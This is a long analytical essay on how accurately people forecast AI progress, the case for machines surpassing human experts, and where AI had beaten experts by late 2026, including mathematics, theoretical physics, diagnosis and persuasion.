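People who follow AI closely can also make inaccurate forecasts. In January 2026 Cotra, the METR researcher who had made the biological anchors forecast, predicted a 50% time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Extending the older trend gave a little under 20 hours, and Cotra had raised the figure in case progress had sped up. Within weeks METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. On the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra called the forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true figure would exceed 100 hours by December.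 METR may never be able to confirm that because it has so few long tasks.

### How closely events have followed *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is unusually easy to grade because it attaches numbers and dates to its story. Its authors grade it by pace, where 1 means events are keeping up with the scenario and 0.5 means they are moving half as fast. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario appeared in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading companies reached $500 billion in June, about two months later, but OpenAI took until October, about six months. On that measure alone, events moved at a third of the predicted pace.

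In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that overall progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. The best score on SWE-bench Verified was far behind. It was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 but reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion. AI's speedup of research was behind, mainly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of the initial speedup.

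The overall figure depends on the weighting. Averaging by category gave between 58% and 66%, while averaging the 15 individual predictions gave 75%. Seven of those predictions were about compute, which had mostly kept to schedule, so the paper reasonably prefers the lower figure.

By August, Lifland and colleagues put the pace of progress at 70–90% of the scenario's. Some of the rise from 65% may come from the change in questions, because they had dropped the oldest predictions, including the ones about benchmarks in mid-2025. They should have expected a pace somewhat below 100%, since the scenario followed its authors' most likely dates, which were earlier than their medians.

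The story was less accurate about politics than about technology. In the scenario, by mid-2026 the Chinese government was merging its AI companies' projects and prioritizing the acquisition of compute, but neither seems to have happened. It also predicted that the leading company would have much better security by then. Its biggest numerical error was predicting that many more Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, when the survey it used showed no increase. The 421 forecasters also overestimated this share, expecting 2% by the end of 2025 when the figure was about 0.6%.

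In August, Lifland and colleagues found that AI's contribution to research was well behind the scenario. In November they calculated that, if METR's estimate for Anthropic is right, the acceleration caused by AI was five months ahead of it. AI's contribution is hard to measure, so it is unclear whether it grew very quickly in three months or one of the estimates is wrong. Revenue and benchmark scores are a firmer basis for comparison, and on those *AI 2027* has been one of the more accurate forecasts of its time.

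The forecasters graded themselves on measures they chose, so their results call for some caution. But they made specific predictions in public and reported their misses, which few others have done.

### What company heads predicted

Amodei made the best-known prediction at a Council on Foreign Relations event in March 2025. He said AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months (Fore, 2025, *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*) and might be writing essentially all of it within a year.

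Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would be writing 90% of code had not come true six months later, according to ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development*. A month after that, Amodei reportedly said that it was true at Anthropic. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that the prediction was probably false even on the most charitable reading, that it was about Anthropic alone. In March 2026, Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder*, whose author had saved the quotation expecting to laugh at it, judged that AI might well be writing more than 90% of all new lines of code.

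The prediction therefore seems to have come true about six months late, if lines are the right measure. In *Dario Amodei*, an online discussion of the claim, one participant rejected that measure and another replied that it was the natural way to count an amount of code. Amodei did talk about the amount of code, which supports counting lines, but a short script can generate thousands of them. Automating 90% of the lines is also far from automating 90% of an engineer's job, because an engineer who no longer types may still spend the day deciding what to build and checking the result.

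Musk's prediction has held up less well. In April 2024 he guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025 (Morris, 2024, *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*). BusinessLIVE (2024) quoted a vaguer version from the same interview, "probably next year, within two years", which extends the deadline to April 2026. If "smarter" means better at some difficult things, the prediction was too easy to be interesting. If it means better at everything a clever person can do, the prediction failed on both dates, because in late 2026 the best models still fell short of the standard Epoch AI sets for its own employees.

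Todd suggests that when company heads say something will happen in six months, people should expect it in six to 18 months. That fits Amodei's prediction about code. Applying the same ratio to AGI would be rash, because the rule comes from a handful of predictions about products that were already on sale, and the companies could partly make those predictions come true by working on the products.

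Success rates differ widely between lists of AI predictions. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts one success among five settled predictions. The failures include those by Amodei and Musk, and Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. But the site collects the loudest claims, which tend to be extreme. The annual State of AI Report, which grades its own year-ahead predictions, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses since 2018. We can't conclude much from either success rate without knowing how likely each prediction seemed at the time.

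### Why ability was underestimated and the economy was not

Todd attributes the low forecasts for AI's abilities to two mistakes. First, Todd often chose a figure halfway between the fast trend and the slow one, because in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress of the previous year would last. The fast trend continued. Second, Todd read small gains on hard tests too literally. When a score grows by a constant factor, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. If a score of 2% doubles every six months, it reaches 32% after two years. A forecaster who sees the first two-point gain and expects two more points every six months will predict 10%.

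Forecasters made a similar mistake about revenue. Few were willing to assume it would more than triple in a year, since even tripling is extraordinary for a large company.

Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. They deserve some credit, because this contradicted a lot of excited commentary. But "no large change" is usually a safe forecast over a year or two, which is why the simple rule of assuming no change did so well in the XPT. It would have been right in almost any year, including the last one before a large change. The forecasters' success supports the view that AI's effects spread slowly, but we can't infer from it how long they will take.

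### Why a good short-range record says little about AGI

No forecast of AGI has yet come true by a definition precise enough to check. In the XPT, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. AI experts gave 9%, although only five of them answered. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, notes that superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on short-range questions about politics and economics. There is little evidence that their skill extends to technology or to dates decades away.

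The superforecasters' answers about AGI weren't consistent either. In a survey after the tournament, about 26% of them gave AGI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2070, but about 38% agreed that it would arise by 2072. Two extra years can't explain the difference, so many of them probably had no settled view.

A benchmark result can favor one AGI date over another only if people who expect those dates also expected different results. Suppose someone thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive in 2030 or 2050. If fast progress on a benchmark had a 60% chance of occurring if AGI arrives in 2030 and a 30% chance if it arrives in 2050, then seeing that progress makes 2030 twice as likely as 2050. If the chance was 60% in both cases, the two dates remain equally likely.

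In the 2025 survey, forecasters who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Epoch AI gives a reason why benchmarks may fail to distinguish them. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued that AGI is decades away because high scores mean less than people think, not because scores will rise slowly. No score can therefore settle his disagreement with someone like Lifland. In the XPT, accuracy on the resolved questions similarly had almost no correlation with people's estimates of existential risk.

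The choice of questions makes the problem worse. Tournaments need questions that resolve soon and have clear answers, and benchmarks suit this well. They also make good targets for AI companies. Some forecasters overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified because they knew companies were working specifically to raise them. Most jobs have no comparable benchmark, so forecasters have little practice at predicting when AI will be able to do them.

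People can discount the evidence too much. Aaronson complains of a "shell game" in which people promise to reconsider once AI does some impressive thing, then pick a harder thing when it does. The recent misses matter for any AGI date that depends on slow progress. The median LEAP expert, for example, didn't expect an 80% time horizon of eight hours until 2030, while Todd's forecast of about six hours by the end of 2026 looked on track in October. If METR measures eight hours in 2027, the panel's forecast will have been three years too late, and its members will have less reason to keep 2050 as their date for AGI.

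## Why expect machines to pass human experts?

Anyone who predicts superintelligence assumes that AI will keep improving after it matches skilled professionals. The usual argument for this has three premises:

1. Machines can learn to do what human experts do.
2. Nothing about the human level makes progress stop there.
3. Machines have advantages that people lack, such as speed and easy copying.

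If all three are true and people keep developing AI, machines will eventually pass the experts. The argument doesn't establish when. It also has to be made separately for each kind of work, so it could hold for mathematics but not for predicting elections.

Alan Turing gave an early version of the argument in a 1951 lecture, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*. He thought that once machines had begun to think, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and added that they wouldn't die and could sharpen their wits on each other. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*). He also argued that such a machine could design better machines, a further claim about the speed of progress. Nick Bostrom's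 *Superintelligence* (2014) set out the advantages of machines in detail.

### Can machines learn what experts do?

An expert's skill comes from a brain, a physical system that has learned from a limited amount of experience. Unless the skill depends on something only living tissue can do, a machine could have it too. It is therefore plausible in principle that machines could pass human experts, but today's methods might still fall short.

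The main evidence for today's methods is that language models make predictably fewer errors as developers add compute and data. Sarma and colleagues note that this pattern has held over several orders of magnitude, but that models still fail on problems unlike those in their training. Some skeptics also argue that current systems can't invent the methods that would replace them, because that takes creative leaps they can't reliably make. Sarma and colleagues expect the most informative evidence to come from training runs that cost $10 billion or more. If models from those runs still struggle with unfamiliar problems, the skeptics will have a much stronger case.

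### Does progress slow down at the human level?

AI Impacts studied how long machines took to cross the range of human ability at particular tasks.

| Task | Starting point | End point | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the highest human rating, 2006 | 49 years |
| Checkers | Respectable amateur, 1952 | World class, 1994 | About 40 years |
| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Beat the top-ranked player, 2017 | Over 30 years |
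| StarCraft | Beginner, 1998 | Beat a strong professional, 2018 | About 20 years |
| Diagnosing diabetic eye disease | Just below expert, 1996 | Level with experts, 2016 | 20 years |
| Classifying photographs | Untrained person, 2012 | Trained person, 2015 | 3 years |

The figures come from separate studies, including Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) and Korzekwa's *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020). For the eye disease, Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* gives the time as about ten years, but its dates are 20 years apart.

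Chess has the best records of machines' progress after they passed people, and that progress didn't slow down. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), the best program's rating rose from about 800 in 1957 to 2902 in 2006, or 43 points a year. By July 2020 it had reached 3558, or 47 points a year since 2006. The 1957 rating is poorly sourced, but it would have to be hundreds of points too high for progress to have slowed markedly.

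A rating difference of d points implies an expected score per game:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Magnus Carlsen's 2882 was the highest human rating on record at the time. A program rated 676 points higher should score about 98% against him, counting a draw as half a point. The comparison is rough because programs earn their ratings mostly against other programs.

These cases support the premise that nothing special happens at the human level. A major limitation is that AI Impacts could measure only crossings that machines had made, so the table can't show how often AI stalls below human level. Most of the cases are also games.

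#### How wide is the human range?

The width of the human range affects how long AI would take to go from matching ordinary professionals to matching the best in the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that the range is narrow, since all human brains have nearly the same design. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* replies that similar designs can perform very differently. A machine can usually be made worse by breaking a random part, but that doesn't mean it was easy to build. A 1957 study of research laboratories found that the most productive scientists often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive.

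Go partly supports both sides. Programs improved slowly for decades, but Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) points out that they then went from never having won a professional game to overwhelming world champion in six months. The time machines take to cross the range of human ability also depends on how much money and computing people put into the problem. Both have grown so much since the chess programs of the 1960s that past crossings, which took decades, are a poor guide to future ones.

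### Copying experts and learning from results

A system that learns by copying experts has difficulty becoming much better than they are. Its developers train it to predict what an expert would do, so it gets a perfect score by matching the expert exactly, mistakes included.

A system that learns from experts' answers can do somewhat better than each individual expert. Suppose three experts each choose the right answer 70% of the time and make unrelated mistakes. A majority of them will be right 78% of the time, and a system that learns their most common answer gets the same benefit. But it will also learn any mistake the experts share.

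The same problem affects grading. In the eye-disease studies that Johnson reviewed, the correct diagnosis was typically the pooled opinion of several experts. An algorithm can beat each specialist on such a test, but the test can't show that the algorithm is better than the panel.

DeepMind's Go programs show how a machine can avoid this limit. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to predict moves from strong players' games and then improved by playing itself. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, used no human games at all. It began with the rules and random play, then repeated a cycle:

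1. A neural network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning.
2. A search looks ahead from those suggestions and finds better moves than the network's first guesses.
3. The program plays games against itself with the moves it found, and the rules of Go settle who won.
4. Training adjusts the network to match the search's moves and predict the winners, which gives the next search a better start.

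DeepMind trained a similar network on human games for comparison. That network predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, yet AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training. Grace reports that AlphaGo Zero also won 89 of 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the world's top-ranked player.

Training on checkable rewards can also keep raising a model's scores past human level, because a program can confirm that code passes its tests even if no human programmer could have written that code.

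Self-play also keeps the difficulty right, which checkable rewards alone don't do, because the opponent is always about as strong as the player. A model learns nothing from a fixed set of coding problems if it fails every attempt or already solves them all, so somebody has to keep finding problems of the right difficulty. Go is also an easy case because games take little compute and nobody disputes the winner.

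### Speed, memory and copies

AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints Bostrom's list of ten advantages of digital minds. One is speed, since neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, whereas a modern processor runs at about two billion cycles a second, ten million times as fast.

That comparison greatly overstates how much faster an AI can think, because a language model needs billions of operations for every word. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* expected AI systems to think about 50 times as fast as people by the end of 2027. *Counting AGIs* quotes Amodei's estimate of 10 to 100 times. At 50 times human speed, a project that takes a person 2,000 hours, or one working year, would take 40 hours. Speed helps most when each step depends on the one before, since hiring more people does little to speed up such work.

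People can keep only four or five chunks of information in mind at once, while software can have far more working memory. It also takes many years to educate a new specialist, but a company can duplicate a trained model in the time it takes to copy a file.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has emphasized that copies of an AI model can pool what they learn. The copies start with identical internal numbers, so each can train on different data, and averaging their adjustments gives every copy the benefit of all the data. People have to share what they know through speech and writing, which is much slower.

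Developers already use this method during training, but a model's internal numbers normally stay fixed once it is in use. If one copy spends a week working out how a client keeps its accounts, the other copies don't gain that knowledge unless the company saves it somewhere they can read it or trains a later model on it. Hinton's advantage is real, but for now it is mostly missing while a model is in use, the stage that resembles professional experience.

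#### How many experts could a company run?

In October 2025, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* made a rough estimate for GPT-5. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

1. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100 chips for running models. From that and from ChatGPT's usage, Epoch AI estimated an output of about 19 trillion tokens a day.
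2. A person thinks at around 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Dividing 19 trillion by that gives about 80 million workers.
3. On METR's tasks, GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens for work that takes a person an hour. That is 800,000 to 8 million tokens for an eight-hour day, which gives 2.4 million to 24 million workers.
4. Combining the two methods gave a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

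Each of these workers does eight hours of work a day, seven days a week:

7,000,000 workers × 56 hours ÷ 2,000 hours ≈ 196,000 expert-years a week

The interval runs from about 11,000 to 8.4 million expert-years. An older method, which divides OpenAI's computing by an estimate of the computing a human brain does, gives only about 100,000 workers.

The term "expert-years" somewhat overstates this capacity, because the estimate covers only tasks that GPT-5 could already do. OpenAI needs most of the capacity for its customers, but 1% of it would amount to 70,000 workers, about seven times Epoch AI's estimate of the combined staff of the leading AI companies.

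The number of AI copies that could run at once is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. It estimates that the AI chips shipped worldwide through 2027 could have enough memory to run 33 million to 171 million agents at once on the most advanced models.

#### Why a million copies don't have a million times the ideas

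A factory with twice the workers and machines can make twice as many cars by doing the same thing twice. But in research, if two teams make the same discovery, the second discovery is mostly worthless, as Phil Trammell of Epoch AI explains in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). Extra researchers help only if they can divide the work and combine the results.

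They may also run short of something else. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a formula from economics in which AI research needs both researchers and computing for experiments. If computing stays fixed and both inputs have equal weight, the formula is:

pace of progress = (½ + ½ × L^(−0.2))^(−5)

L is the number of researchers relative to today. Multiplying it by 10 makes progress 2.8 times as fast, and multiplying it by 100 makes progress 6 times as fast. With unlimited researchers, the second term vanishes and the speedup reaches its maximum of 2⁵, or 32. This is close to Forethought's figure of about 30.

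The maximum depends heavily on the exponent, which nobody has measured well. Changing the exponent from −0.2 to −0.1 raises the maximum to 1,024, and changing it to −0.5 lowers the maximum to 4. (The outer exponent also changes, to −10 and −2 respectively.) So the formula is a good reason to expect diminishing returns, but it doesn't show where they become severe.

Copies of one model also tend to have the same blind spots. A million copies of GPT-5 would probably have failed most of the METR tasks that GPT-5 failed on every attempt.

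### Does human writing set the limit?

Language models learn first from text that people wrote, so perhaps they can only rearrange what people already know. Some critics call them "stochastic parrots", meaning they produce fluent language by matching patterns without understanding it. Sarma and colleagues also cite an estimate that developers will run out of high-quality public text between 2026 and 2032.

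Training on human text may not limit a model to human skill, because the text only has to bring the model to the point where it sometimes succeeds. Rewarding it for answers that can be checked can then improve it further, using problems that the model generates or a company supplies, much as self-play improved Go programs.

Mathematical results from 2026 have seriously weakened the objection. No human text contained a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, so OpenAI's model can't have copied one. The objection still has some force in fields such as literary criticism or management, where no program can score a new idea, and human examples and judgments remain the main guide to good work.

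### What if the feedback is slow or unclear?

Most expert work doesn't produce quick, definite results the way a proof or a game does. In business strategy, for example, thinking faster doesn't make the results arrive sooner. Wiblin warns that AI's progress on long, messy tasks could lag many years behind its progress on programming, even inside AI companies.

Human experts also get limited feedback on their work. A consultant may see the results of a few dozen strategies in a career, while a machine could learn from the records of thousands of companies. Developers can also ask people to judge the machine's work. This helps as long as the judges can recognize work better than they could produce, but it stops helping when they can't tell which of two good answers is better.

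Skills learned from checkable tasks might also carry over to work that has no automatic score. The Remote Labor Index tests this with freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with a paid professional's. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark came out. Anthropic's Fable 5 later did so on 15.8%.

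Some of that gain came from better software around the models, and the AI still fell short on five projects out of six. The 2026 results therefore suggest that some skill carries over, but they do not answer most of this objection.

### Can AI learn on the job?

Employees usually become more useful during their first year because they keep learning. Continual learning means gaining new skills this way without losing old ones. Today's models mostly can't do this because their training ends before anyone uses them. They can take notes, but notes don't build skill nearly as well as practice does.

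Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, has a broader objection, which Sarma and colleagues describe as the view that systems built to predict the next word lack a model of the world, sensory contact with it, and the ability to plan. He proposes training AI to form abstract representations from observation instead. In 2024 he said human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer. He therefore accepts that machines can match people but doubts the current method and the early dates.

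Such doubts were common. In a survey for a 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The survey predates the results of 2026. The answer also depends on whether "current approaches" include training on checkable rewards, which adds something new to a language model without replacing it.

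The researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, and he created the ARC benchmarks to measure it. Every leading model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when it came out, according to *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026). GPT-6 Astra has since scored 62.7% in the standard setup. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scores 48%, although that figure comes from a different set of the benchmark's games.

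ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model worked out the rules of unfamiliar games, expressed them as logical statements and invented a shorthand for keeping track of them. This is a model of a small world, which counts against the claim that language models can't form world models at all. But the AI received each game as text, so LeCun's concern about the physical world remains.

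Part of the earlier weakness came from the test setup. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that the score of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games when it kept its earlier reasoning and condensed long histories instead of losing them.

Remembering the last few hundred moves is still much easier than learning a profession over several years. *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff*, a forum post, predicts AI that reasons fast but learns slowly, and suggests that such systems might invent nothing substantially new until the 2040s. Given the Navier–Stokes proof, that forecast seems too pessimistic about invention, at least in mathematics.

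Wiblin notes that coding agents also became far more useful in late 2025 without any visible progress on continual learning. AI can therefore do more without it than many skeptics expected. But none of these results involve a model that improves at one job for months, so they don't show whether AI can replace an experienced colleague.

### Are some experts already near the limit?

In some fields, chance may leave little room to do better than a trained person. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), using the prediction of elections and other political events as an example. Many of the errors that good forecasters make there come from events that nobody could have foreseen.

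A small calculation shows how tight the limit can be. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. Lower is better. Suppose an event really has a 70% chance. The average scores would be:

| Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| 50%, a pure guess | 0.25 |
| 60%, a good but imperfect forecast | 0.22 |
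| 70%, the true chance | 0.21 |

A perfect forecaster scores only 0.01 lower than someone whose estimate was off by ten percentage points. Greater intelligence could not lower the perfect forecaster's score further with the same information.

The best reply is that machines might have more information. An AI that could read every local newspaper and poll might learn that the event's chance is 95% instead of 70%, and then a perfect forecast would score about 0.05. More information can improve forecasts further in some fields than in others, and nobody knows the limit for most fields.

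The mathematics, coding and game results of 2026 are not relevant to this objection, because luck plays almost no part in whether a proof is correct or a program works. They show how far machines can surpass human experts where there is plenty of room for improvement, but they don't justify assuming the same margin in politics or the stock market.

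## In which knowledge work do machines already beat experts?

By late 2026, AI had beaten human experts at solving open problems in mathematics, diagnosing simulated patients and persuading people, and it could do research-level calculations in theoretical physics almost without error. It was still far behind people at running a business and barely better than chance at choosing between two research proposals.

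In the fields where AI leads, somebody else has set a clear goal and the result arrives quickly. Most jobs mix this kind of work, often called clean, with messy work, in which the goal shifts, other people have to cooperate, and it can take months to find out whether a decision was right.

### Mathematics

In December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved within six months. That is more than in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025, so the pace was over 60 times the average for that period. The most resolved in any earlier year was four.

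The count includes problems that mathematicians solved with heavy help from AI. The most famous is the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are spread out. Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, proved it in November with the company's internal Claude models.

Nobody ran a controlled contest between machines and mathematicians on these problems, so the comparison rests on mathematicians' decades of failed attempts. Those failures are strong evidence that machines beat experts when the problem is famous, but weak evidence when only a few people tried it briefly. Ranking problems by how often they are mentioned helps, because it favors those that many people cared about. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a note from August, suggests a similar measure, the rate at which problems fall from lists that mathematicians drew up years ago. The number of new papers is a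 worse guide, because although submissions had doubled in some areas in under a year, it is hard to tell what AI's contributions are worth.

OpenAI released the largest batch of results on October 6, with papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems. The model fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 234 problems, and solved special cases of another 27%. The full solutions amount to 6% of the problems it tried. The paper's very rough estimate is $100 to $1,000 of computing per result. If the failures cost as much as the successes, each full solution cost between $1,700 and $17,000. OpenAI has withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for work at this level. Of the results, 42% have a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every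 step.

Only 21% of OpenAI's results were counterexamples, single cases that disprove a general claim. Some had suspected that AI mostly finds counterexamples, because a machine can search for them by brute force. Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results from the past decade.

The machines' advantage seems to come from persistence and wide reading. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture about how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. According to Wiblin, the model listed the possible ways to disprove the conjecture, worked through them until only one was left, and kept working on it. The technique it needed came from a distant branch of mathematics that few people working on the problem would have known. Most mathematicians also believed the conjecture,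 so few had spent time trying to refute it.

Carolyn Johnson's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* describes a smaller test, in which 30 mathematicians met at Harvard in June to grade four AI systems' answers to ten research problems. Answers to seven of the problems passed, but that figure combines the four systems' results, so any one of them may have done worse.

In all these cases, people had already posed the question, often very precisely. Mathematicians also decide which questions are worth asking and build the theories that make them answerable, and a count of solved problems doesn't measure that work.

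#### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

One of October's results, on a puzzle called 3-SAT, shows both how strong the machines are and how far a famous result can be from practical use. The puzzle consists of a set of on-off switches and a list of conditions, each naming three switches, such as "A is on, or B is off, or C is on". The task is to decide whether some setting of the switches satisfies every condition.

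Trying every setting works but quickly becomes hopeless. With n switches there are 2ⁿ settings, about a billion for 30 switches, and each extra switch doubles the number. Cleverer methods existed, but their running time still grew exponentially. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that this was unavoidable. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis holds that for some fixed number c above zero, every method needs at least this much time:

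2^(c × n)

A better algorithm could lower c, but there would be a floor it could never get below.

OpenAI's AI found an algorithm that gets below any such floor. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives its running time, which, apart from a factor that grows much more slowly, is:

2^(K × n × log log n ÷ √(log n))

K is a constant, and the part after n shrinks toward zero as the puzzle grows. However small c is, the exponent eventually falls below c × n, so the hypothesis is false. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another refutation, found by an internal Claude model. Two computer scientists soon posted simpler proofs.

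The part after n shrinks very slowly. If we set K aside and use base-2 logarithms, it falls to a half only when there are 2²⁵⁶ switches, a number with 78 digits. The actual algorithm needs even larger puzzles before it helps. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from OpenAI's own settings that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2^131,071 switches and conditions, a number with more than 39,000 digits. No computer could store such a puzzle, so the discovery won't make any existing software faster.

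It matters a great deal to theorists, though, because they had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard, such as finding a large group of people in a network who all know each other. Those arguments no longer work. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's earlier October results either, but had no doubt that some would follow once mathematicians understood the ideas. A machine can therefore beat experts at a proof years before anyone finds a practical use for the result.

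### Calculations in theoretical physics

Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) built *TheoPhysEval* by asking specialists for the hardest problems they could think of that had a definite, unpublished answer. They collected 50, in fields from fluid flow to quantum gravity. They estimate that a typical one would take a world expert about a day or less, and an expert in a neighboring specialty much longer.

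With web search and code execution but no hints, GPT-6 Astra got 49 right for a total of $116. Several of its answers looked wrong until the specialists rechecked their own solutions and found that the mistakes were theirs. Without web access it got 46, the same score as Claude Opus 5.5. Chandra and colleagues ran each test only once and treat differences of this size as within the margin of error. They infer that the models have memorized much of the physics literature, since many of the problems need formulas that a person would have to look up.

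The evidence for human performance is weaker than the evidence for the machine's, because no physicist sat the test under the same conditions. The specialists supplied the answers and the estimates of difficulty, and some used AI to work out their solutions. The problems are also what Chandra and colleagues call "turn-the-crank" research, in which a physicist adapts a known technique to a new case. In one, the solver redoes a published calculation about five-dimensional black holes in four dimensions.

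Agents haven't yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics on their own. Chandra and colleagues suggest that this is because calculation comes late in research, after somebody has built a theory, posed a good question about it and made that question calculable. If the problem proves too hard, a good physicist finds an easier one that is just as interesting. In the group's experience, current agents are poor at changing direction like this, and when asked for new problems they dwell on details that people find dull. The group acknowledges that these are impressions, and other physicists may have had better luck.

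### Diagnosis and persuasion

Medical problems are usually less clear-cut than physics problems, but an evaluation can make them more so. In Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the company's system MAI-DxO and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests until they settled on a diagnosis.

| Cases | AI correct | Physicians correct |
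|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The physicians had reference materials for the hard cases, so memory alone doesn't explain the AI's lead on them. But in a hospital, a generalist would normally refer such a patient to a specialist, and the comparison didn't include specialists. The AI's lead is smaller on the emergency cases, which are closer to what most doctors see, but it is still 33 percentage points.

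A simulated patient also answers whatever the doctor asks, while a real one may be confused, forget a symptom or refuse a test. On a ward, the doctor may also have to act before the results come back. The study is good evidence that AI reasons better than generalists from the information in a case file, but weaker evidence about how well AI would gather that information from real patients.

AI does well at persuasion, even though the work involves other people. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donation result is hard to dismiss because people gave money rather than just ticking a box.

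The result also shows that work with people isn't always messy. A fundraiser's appeal has one goal, and anyone can count the money it raises. Much of the persuading in an office is messier. A manager who wins an argument with a colleague has to work with that colleague the next day, and may learn only much later that the colleague was right.

### Professional work, one piece at a time

Three tests have compared AI with professionals on ordinary office and freelance work. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got very different results on the three.

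| Test | What the AI has to do | Fable 5's result |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | A single, well-specified computer task from one of 44 professions | Graders preferred the human's work less than 5% of the time |
| Remote Labor Index | A complete freelance project | Matched or beat the professional on 15.8% |
| AA-Briefcase | A month of work, such as product management, from thousands of disorganized files | Met every requirement on about 3% |

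Experienced professionals wrote the tasks in OpenAI's GDPval, drawing on their own fields. When it came out in September 2025, the best models beat people about 40% of the time. Wiblin points out that human graders produced that figure, while AI graders produced the one in the table, and humans might well grade more harshly. But less than a year earlier, the AI graders had preferred the human work, so AI must have improved a good deal.

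The Remote Labor Index still uses human judges. They are probably stricter, which would explain part of the drop from GDPval, but more of it probably comes from the size of the jobs. An AI can write a good paragraph of an architect's report and still produce drawings that are inconsistent with each other.

AA-Briefcase has the lowest score partly because an AI must meet every requirement of a task to pass it. If a task has 20 separate requirements and the AI meets each one 84% of the time, it will meet all 20 only 3% of the time. A score of 3% could therefore come from an AI that does most of the work well. Wiblin gives no score for people on this test, and they would presumably miss some requirements too. But a client who receives a strategy with three things missing still has to work out what they are.

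### Running a business

Tests that put AI in charge of a whole business more closely resemble messy real-world work. In a simulation called Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with $500 and tries to make as much money as it can from a vending machine. According to Wiblin, models ended with about $1,000 in mid-2025 and about $10,000 a year later. The test's creators think a good human player could make over $60,000.

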